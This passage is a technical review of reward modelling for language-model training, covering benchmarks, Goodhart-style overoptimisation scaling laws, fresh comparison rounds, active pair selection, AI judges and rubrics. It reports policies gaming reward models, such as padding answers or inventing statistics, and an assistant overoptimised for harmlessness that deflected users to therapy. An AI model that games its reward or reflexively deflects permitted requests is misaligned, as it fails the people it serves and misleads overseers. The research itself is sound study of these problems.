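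These results are only indirect evidence about learning from comparisons. ReWind and another model learned mainly from measures of progress, and the third was GPT-5 with written instructions. Human judgements were used only to test the models.

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, which robot datasets usually filter out. They tested this by adding examples of failures to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but did little for tool use. Adding a frame-by-frame reward for each failure improved accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring.

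The examples came from the same tasks as the test, and human preferences on those tasks had helped select the frame-by-frame rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can use information about failures when it has the right examples, but not that examples from one task would help with another.

Tian and colleagues argue that the main problem is not missing information about force and touch, which a camera does not record, because people judge such failures correctly without it. Another proposal is to have the reward model output an uncertainty estimate, so that developers know when to distrust it. This is difficult for a model trained only on successes, which provide little basis for estimating how often it mistakes a failure for a success.

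### What benchmark scores predict

Most preference datasets come with held-out pairs, which measure how well a reward model handles new comparisons similar to those it was trained on. Benchmarks are meant to cover a wider range. In most of RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. On average, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

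*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering 37 kinds of helpfulness request and 12 kinds of harmful request, with more than 18,000 pairs of answers from 14 language models. It also includes a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must rank one good answer above every weaker one in a list. Each list has at least two weaker answers, so guessing succeeds at most a third of the time. The table shows four of the 19 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier and since replaced.

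| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b, a trained reward model | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B, a trained reward model | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b, a trained reward model | 56.2% | 35.5% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

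Of the two leading trained models, Eurus was better on helpfulness but clearly worse on harmlessness, so a single overall ranking would mislead a developer who needed only one of these qualities.

The Eurus reward model's score of 82% measures its agreement with GPT-4, which produced the benchmark's labels, rather than with people. On a sample of the helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time. If Eurus's disagreements with GPT-4 were independent of GPT-4's disagreements with people, Eurus would agree with people on about 66% of pairs. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the disagreements may well be related.

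Developers mostly care whether a high benchmark score leads to a better assistant. Zhou and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several answers and measured the quality of the chosen answers on other tests. Rankings on their benchmark correlated positively with that quality, and more strongly than rankings on the original RewardBench did. The benchmark's best-of-N part predicted quality better than its pairwise part. In a smaller check by Le and colleagues, reward models trained with ANCHOR were more accurate on UltraFeedback pairs than those trained without it, and they picked the best of four answers 2.2 percentage points more often.

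Both checks involve choosing among answers that a policy has already written. Training a policy on the scores is a harder test, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. Policies trained on Pathmanathan and Huang's corrected reward model for the BeaverTails data gave slightly less harmful answers than those trained on the original, as judged by Google's Gemini, although the corrected model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was nearly two points lower. A difference of a point or two in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will train the better assistant.

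### What this means for helpfulness

Unlike the reward model for the backflip, one for helpfulness will always have to judge answers to requests outside its training data, and doing badly on these can have little effect on its average score. If 95% of requests are familiar and the model picks the better answer for 79% of those but only 61% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 78%.

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar requests are unlikely to be random. A model trained mostly on technical questions may have learned to give thorough answers high scores. When someone writes that their father died an hour ago and asks what to do first, it may score two pages on probate above the three sentences they need. A policy trained on those scores would learn to give the longer answer.

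Comparisons from the new situation are the most dependable remedy in these studies, but they are expensive to collect for many situations. If 100 kinds of request each needed the 8,900 pairs that the small Llama model used for HelpSteer3, the total would be 890,000. Fewer would probably be enough, since a reward model trained on one helpfulness dataset was already much better than guessing on the others. RMGAP suggests that less carries over between situations, because reward models often chose badly there even when the request stated what the user wanted. Since nobody has measured how much these situations overlap, developers with a fixed budget would probably do better to spread their comparisons across more kinds of request, and to include pairs in which the worse answer has the usual signs of a good one.

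## Training against the reward model and collecting fresh comparisons

The answers that a reward model has to score change during training, even if the kinds of request users send do not, because training changes the policy that writes them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. The policy therefore drifts towards answers that raters never compared, and its errors concentrate where the reward model scores them too highly. A simple example is the Pong players that learned from early clips alone and rallied endlessly without trying to win.

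### How high scores mislead

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the scores is enough to make the top-scoring answer worse than its score suggests. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary equally from answer to answer. On average, half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the average is then error. If one point is the standard deviation of true quality, the top scorer of 16 answers would score about 2.5 points above average but be only about 1.25 points better than average.

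Errors of this kind make the scores too optimistic, but choosing the highest-scoring answer is still best, and true quality keeps rising as the search widens. Quality falls only if the errors grow as answers become less like the ones raters compared. A reward model that favours length can lower quality in this way, because the policy keeps adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

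### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring the fall with human raters would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a simulated rater, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Its scores served as the gold reward. Gao's team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels. They then used these smaller models to improve a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and checked the results against the gold reward.

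Two formulas described the results:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms throughout. α governs the initial rise in R, and β governs how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients to the data separately for each method.

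The table works through best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which here means choosing from 147 answers, though choosing from 16 already provides 90% of that peak. Choosing from 60,000 gives barely more gain than choosing from four, although the small reward model's own score is highest at 60,000.

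Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. It then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is little guide to a safe limit for the other. When the researchers plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

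The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher and the gold model scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, which is a worse answer than the sponge but had a higher gold reward, 0.55. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and the larger gold model, and Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

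### How the turning point depends on the data

More comparisons led to a higher gold reward and weaker overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this most fully with a reward model of 12 million parameters, but they found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. Under the formula, halving β in the worked example would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs, and would raise the best N from 147 to about 24 million.

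In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the reward models averaged 0.686 on held-out pairs. Four passes lowered this only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to beat guessing, though Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of their other internal results.

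Neither a larger policy nor a penalty on KL divergence moved the turning point much. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

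For best-of-N, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, so the KL budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend means raising N in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the data allows a search through about twice as many answers. Their √log M law fitted well from 600 comparisons upwards, with no obvious threshold at 2,000. They built on language models that were several years newer, which may explain the difference.

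Their theory also describes a reward model that would never be overoptimised. It would score each answer at its expected quality given all the labels, so an answer that the labels give no information about would get an average score. The policy's average score would then equal its true average quality, however strongly it was optimised. An ordinary reward model does not move its scores towards the average for unfamiliar answers, and training pushes the policy towards those it scores too highly.

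### Evidence beyond the simulated rater

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably not the only feature these policies learn to exploit.

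Bai and colleagues found signs of overoptimisation in reward models trained on human comparisons. They split their data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one and checked it with the other. The two models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored it higher. Larger reward models were more robust. This test can miss errors that both halves of the data share, such as a preference for confident answers, so it probably understates the problem.

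As a more direct check, raters compared versions of the policy saved at different points in training. They preferred later versions to the starting policy by a growing margin, but a smaller one than the reward model's scores predicted.

An earlier assistant from the same project was overoptimised for harmlessness but probably not for helpfulness. It recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn, so its harmlessness scores soon reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range. A goal as broad as helpfulness may therefore take longer to overoptimise than a narrow one, because it is harder to score well on. The researchers partly corrected the overoptimisation for harmlessness by training on more requests for help.

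### Comparing the current policy's answers

The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy improves. Raters compare the current policy's answers, including ones the reward model overrates, and the next reward model, trained on their choices, gives those answers lower scores.

Roughly once a week for about five weeks, Bai and colleagues had raters compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. They used several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which would leave raters with less to compare.

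The researchers already had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and 52,000 from a best-of-N stage, and the weekly rounds added 22,000. Raters clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the weekly rounds, but it had also learned from more data and with better settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another with about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Raters preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so fresh comparisons improved the policy more than the same number of old ones.

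Bai and colleagues think their raters probably improved during the project. If so, some of the gain came from more careful labels rather than better answers to compare.

Meta repeated the process on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million human comparisons for helpfulness and safety, collected in weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Before each new round of training, the researchers gathered comparisons on the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. They trained five successive versions of the assistant this way, and the reward models were still improving as data accumulated. But each batch also made the dataset larger, so this is weaker evidence that fresh comparisons help than the test by Bai and colleagues, which used datasets of equal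 size.

Repeated rounds can also make a policy lose abilities it had. Meta's third version was trained only on the best answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

Gao and colleagues estimated what repeated rounds could achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

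R = k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The new rounds therefore add β × d × log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again only as an illustration, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.8, and covering the same distance in four rounds would give 4.3.

That is almost certainly too optimistic, because later comparisons are harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy on answers from the starting model, 70% on those from the best-of-N stage and 67% on those from the weekly rounds. Good answers tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank. In Meta's helpfulness data, accuracy was 81% when raters called one answer significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

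### Updating both models after every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortened the rounds from a week to a batch of 64 comparisons. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of the Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, programming, mathematics and other subjects. A simulated rater supplied one comparison for each prompt. Each batch went through the same steps:

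1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts.
2. For each prompt, the program looks at all 120 possible pairs and selects the one whose result would probably be most informative.
3. The simulated rater chooses the better answer in each selected pair.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels.
5. The policy learns from the updated reward model, on these prompts and on 64 others for which nobody supplies labels. Training contrasts the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

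The method continues with the same two models instead of training new ones from scratch, which makes such frequent updates affordable. Earlier attempts at continual updating tended to collapse after a number of batches. To prevent this, the researchers added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal:

signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − 0.5 + ε

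If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The paper shows that the nudge works but does not explain why. One plausible reason is that making a bad answer less likely does not specify what should replace it, so a policy pushed away from bad answers as strongly as it is pulled towards good ones can end up producing nonsense.

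Training also penalises the policy for moving too far from a running average of its recent versions. Because the penalty isn't measured from the original model, the policy can still change a lot over many batches.

### Choosing pairs by what they would reveal

To find informative pairs, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model. All learn from the same labels, but each starts from different random values and includes a random part that never changes. Their predictions converge where labels are plentiful but continue to differ elsewhere. Together, the networks add less than 5% to the size of the model.

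For each pair, every network predicts the chance that the rater will prefer the first answer, and the program selects the pair for which these predictions vary most. The variance helps distinguish pairs the networks haven't learned to judge from pairs whose answers are about equally good. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they agree that the answers are close, and the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right.

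In one example, the task is to decide whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a comparison of "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." The method instead selected a pair in which one answer classified the comment as positive and the other as neutral.

Christiano and colleagues had also chosen pairs by how much their reward models disagreed, with mixed results, but they used only three models. The new study used more, but it differs in so many other ways that the larger number may not explain its success.

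### Ten times fewer labels, and the projected thousand

The researchers compared this method with offline training, in which the starting policy writes all the answers and the reward model is finished before the policy begins to learn. On 1,000 new prompts, they measured how often the simulated rater would prefer each policy's answers to the starting policy's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method performed as well as offline training did with 200,000.

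Under the earlier assumptions of five minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, this would cut the cost from about $333,000 to $33,000. Collecting labels in small batches need not be slow. With 64 raters working at once, 20,000 labels would take about 26 hours, plus the computing time between batches.

Continual updating with randomly chosen pairs also beat offline training by a wide margin, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The researchers also tested periodic retraining, which is closer to what Bai and colleagues did, but its first update came after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it was still identical to offline training. Training the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model, as DPO does, did not produce competitive results.

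Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels would match 1 billion with offline training. Nobody collected either number. They fitted the same kind of curve to each method's results and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The saving depends mostly on the ratio between the two values of b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, this ratio must be about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, 1 million labels would match about 230 million rather than 1 billion. The projection goes five times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training, so a small error in either curve has a large effect. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, with no ceiling and no overoptimisation.

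The √log M law doesn't rule out the projection, because it assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work the case where developers use earlier labels to choose new pairs.

A more serious limitation for helpfulness is that the rater was a reward model rather than a person. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, so its standards were at least more complex than anything the 9-billion-parameter policy could express. Its labels included random variation, since it chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities. But it applied one standard to every prompt, whereas human raters run out of time and may want different things, as a doctor and a patient might. The same reward model also judged the final policies. If it had favoured answers with invented statistics, as Wen's evaluators did, a policy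 that learned to invent them would have scored better on the final test.

With real raters, the method should still reduce the number of labels needed, because it requests fewer labels for pairs with predictable results, but it cannot make the labels more accurate. If most raters make the same mistake, the 100 networks will all learn it, and the program will stop requesting labels for the pairs it affects. If raters disagree because they want different things, the networks will all learn to predict the average choice, and their agreement will again look like certainty. The study shows how to learn a consistent standard from fewer comparisons, but real raters are only partly consistent.

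### Other ways to choose pairs

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of active selection, tested on a narrower range of prompts, gave savings of two to five times. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) changed how the policy generates answers instead of selecting among finished ones. In some pairs, one answer comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates the changes made by training so far, and the other from a version pulled back towards the starting policy. In the rest, both answers come from the current policy. They prove that fitting these comparisons moves the policy in nearly the direction that would most increase the true reward, which ordinary sampling does not guarantee.

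In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater for a Llama policy of the same size. With repeated rounds of DPO, the method cut labelling and computing costs by more than 40%.

| Method | Labels needed to match 100 with the comparison method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Fewer than 10 | Offline training |
| Earlier active selection, as Asghari and colleagues summarise it | 20 to 50 | Varies |
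| Feng and colleagues | Fewer than 60 | Other sampling methods, also with repeated rounds |

The savings are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues used a stronger baseline that already collected comparisons on the current policy's answers, while the tenfold figure includes the benefit of collecting them this way.

Seeking out uncertain answers can also slow learning. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) studied methods that favour answers whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In one of their examples, a good answer is worth 1 point and two bad ones are worth 0 each. How the bad answers compare with the good one is uncertain, so the method keeps sampling the bad ones. But it then compares them with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty. With some settings, there is at least a 16% chance that the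 policy stays half a point or more below the best achievable result for about 11,000 rounds.

Always including an answer from the starting policy doesn't solve this, because if that policy mostly writes poor answers, the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the version before it, so that the standard rises as the policy improves. They prove that this avoids the very long delays, but only in a simplified setting with a fixed set of answers and no prompts.

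All these methods choose which answers to compare, but they take prompts from a fixed collection or, in the simplified theory, leave them out. For helpfulness, the choice of prompts may matter more, since reward models fail most often on requests unlike those in their training data. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method to choose prompts as well. If the networks' scores for replies to bereaved people differed, for example, a program could send raters more requests of that kind, provided the collection contained them.

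## AI judges and written criteria in place of human comparisons

Choosing informative pairs yields more information per comparison, but the label still records only which answer someone preferred. In her 2018 talk, Askell suggested that systems should also learn why people prefer one answer to another. A system that knows people's reasons can predict their answers to questions they haven't been asked, as in her example of the omelette and the 1,000 hot dogs.

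She described debate as the method for finding such reasons. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and valuable information. For example, if the question is which bicycle to buy, one system might recommend a road bike and the other a fixed-gear bike that costs $100 less. The first then points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the hills matter more to the buyer than $100, no true reply will win the debate, and the other system should concede. Over many debates, the systems would learn from wins and losses which reasons people find compelling, much as a program learns to play Go.

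Debate works only if each debater can expose the other's lies and the judge responds to good reasons. Askell thought there might be a threshold of rationality and goodness above which debate would strengthen people's better judgement, and below which the systems would learn to appeal to people's worst instincts. In early trials, two people debated topics such as quantum computing in front of a judge who didn't know the subject. The judges seemed to move towards the right answer, but Askell said there was too little data to be sure.

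There is some recent evidence that reasons generalise better than examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained language models with 4 billion parameters on simple behaviours, such as putting the final answer in a box. The training used mathematics problems, and the models were then tested on other requests. The paper reports that the behaviours transferred better when training included the reason for them. The models imitated text instead of learning a reward from choices, so the result supports Askell's argument only indirectly.

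Developers can also skip the debate, write down the reasons themselves as general principles or detailed criteria, and have a language model apply them.

### The same request as a comparison, a principle and a rubric

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The policy writes two answers, and a rater compares them and picks answer A. The label carries at most one bit, so the reward model has to infer from thousands of other labels whether A won because of its plain wording, its warning or its length.

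A principle might be "choose the answer that someone without medical training could act on safely". It specifies the quality that matters and applies to many other requests, but an AI judge has to decide what it means for the particular request.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. The example below is invented, but its weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025): 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

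| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Names symptoms that call for urgent help | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unexplained technical terms | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Score | 3.6 in total | 2.9 / 3.6 = 0.81 | 1.7 / 3.6 = 0.47 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. A scores higher, which matches the rater's choice, and the rubric also shows what A lacks. But these criteria are of little use for a request about a wedding speech, which needs its own rubric.

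### AI feedback guided by principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used written principles to teach harmlessness. A language model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the policy learned to imitate the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

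In the general method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons and the rest of the training loop stays the same. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) warn in *RLTHF* that the quality of the labels depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, the difficulty of the task, and the judge's ability and biases.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes an example of instructions for an AI judge. The judge reads a user's message, the assistant's answer and a constitution, which is a written set of rules for the assistant. For each rule, it reports whether the answer followed the rule, violated it or fell outside its scope. It then decides separately whether the answer helped.

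The instructions settle several awkward cases. Openly declining a harmful part of a request counts as helping with that part, even if the refusal is brief, but the assistant must still help with the rest. An answer counts as unhelpful if the assistant justifies it by citing its own rules when the user hasn't asked about them. So even with a full constitution, the judge needs a concept of helpfulness, and the developers have to add guidance for cases where that concept might differ from theirs.

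### Forty million pairs and fewer than 20 annotators

AI labels cost so little that they can cover far more pairs than people could judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team at Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of them. The pairs' original labels were poor, and adding 12 million of the pairs to the training data unchecked brought almost no improvement.

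The team therefore used a small number of human judgements to guide the labelling of the rest:

1. People check a small set of pairs. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but they make the final judgement themselves.
2. A reward model learns from AI-labelled pairs, and the team tests it on the pairs that people checked.
3. For each tested pair, a program looks for up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It takes the full eight if the reward model got the tested pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the model got it right.
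4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their instructions include similar examples that people have already checked.

After eight rounds covering about 1 million pairs, the process ran without people. Two reward models and AI judges selected which of the remaining pairs to keep. One reward model was trained only on human-checked pairs, and the other was the best from the earlier rounds. The final dataset had 26 million pairs. The team also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed.

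Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, and fewer than 500,000 pairs received full human verification. The number of verified pairs may be much lower, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, which would come to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in nine months. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, 100,000 annotations would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

This small human contribution accounted for most of the gain. In a single-round test, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the score was 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it.

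Much of the benefit came from annotators' tools and instructions rather than their unaided preferences. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, as raters usually do in RLHF, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding a description of the task and what to look for brought the score to 72.1. Adding search engines and AI assistants as well brought it to 74.2, a gain eight times as large as the gain from unaided labels.

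The team also relabelled its human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

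The last row probably makes the method look better than it is, because the reference labels came from the same annotation project and follow the same guidelines. Annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Skywork's results are therefore strong evidence that AI can extend human judgement where a careful person can find the better answer. They are weaker evidence about requests where people want different things. The team acknowledges that its fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

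Even so, quality made up for much of the lack of quantity. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A small Llama policy trained with the new reward model also improved, averaging 40.9 on four tests of its answers, compared with 34.4 when trained with the best earlier reward model.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

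Xu and colleagues tried to save human effort by asking people only about pairs that an AI judge had probably labelled wrongly.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and some criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. A program sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. It trusts the label where they agree strongly and reverses it where the reward model strongly disagrees. People label pairs where the disagreement is weaker.
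4. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times. The process then repeats.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the 161,000 pairs, or about 9,700, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on new pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of 93,000 pairs. These gains depended on the human labels. In a version that began with a weaker AI judge, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when they were included.

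The researchers then trained policies on Anthropic's data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model. The policy trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of the time. One trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs won 52.5%, and one trained with human labels for every pair won 55.7%.

However, the researchers reused labels from existing public datasets instead of collecting new ones. They first trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those for summaries. The "human" standard in these experiments is therefore partly based on a reward model's predictions, and producing it required the complete set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

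Xu and colleagues explain that human errors tend to occur in the same hard pairs that their method selects, so leaving the errors in would have penalised it unfairly. A policy trained on the altered labels also won more often than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the changes removed more errors than they added. But a real project would also send its raters the pairs they are most likely to misjudge or disagree about, and no one would have corrected their answers. Raters with fewer pairs to label could spend longer on each, which might offset some of this difficulty. The saving of more than 90% is best read as what targeting could achieve with unusually consistent raters.

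### Rubrics as a training signal

Gunjal and colleagues replaced the reward model with rubrics. For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained then writes 16 answers, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each one. The judge either checks the criteria one at a time or reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall, although separate checks make it easier to see why an answer got its score.

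One study tested several training signals on a 7-billion-parameter policy, using about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| AI judge's mark after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
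| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Marking with rubrics clearly did better than marking without a rubric or reference answer. Access to a reference answer helped about as much, raising the score from 23.9% to 31.7% without any rubric. Machine-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only when the language model had a reference answer, so the method still depended on expert knowledge.

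HealthBench also favours this method because it scores answers against written criteria. In separate experiments on multiple-choice science questions, which are not marked with a rubric, the relative gain over an unaided judge was 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The study also did not train a reward model on human comparisons, so it doesn't show that models learn more from rubrics than from comparisons.

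Rubrics still need to cover many kinds of request. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one general list of criteria, such as "the response is concise", for every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it left out what particular questions required.

*Autorubric* (2026) uses a small set of expert criteria, about 3,000 across 402 prompts (an average of 7.44 each). After training on four-fifths of the prompts, the policy met every criterion on 30 of the remaining 81, up from 21, and its answers became a third shorter. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to decide when to stop training, so the gain may be slightly inflated. The policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about facts. Rewarding a policy for stating correct facts can't supply facts it doesn't know.

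### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model is scalar, meaning it outputs a number without any explanation. Some newer ones write an analysis of the answers before giving a verdict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares both types on several benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small errors regardless of style. PPE Preference consists of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, and JudgeBench has difficult questions with checkable answers.

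| Model | How it scores | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Scalar | 75.4% | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| J1-Llama, 70 billion | Reasons first | 82.7% | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Skywork's model, 8 billion | Scalar | 92.8% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| All of Skywork's AI judges combined | Language models vote | 89.0% | 75.7% | 87.8% |

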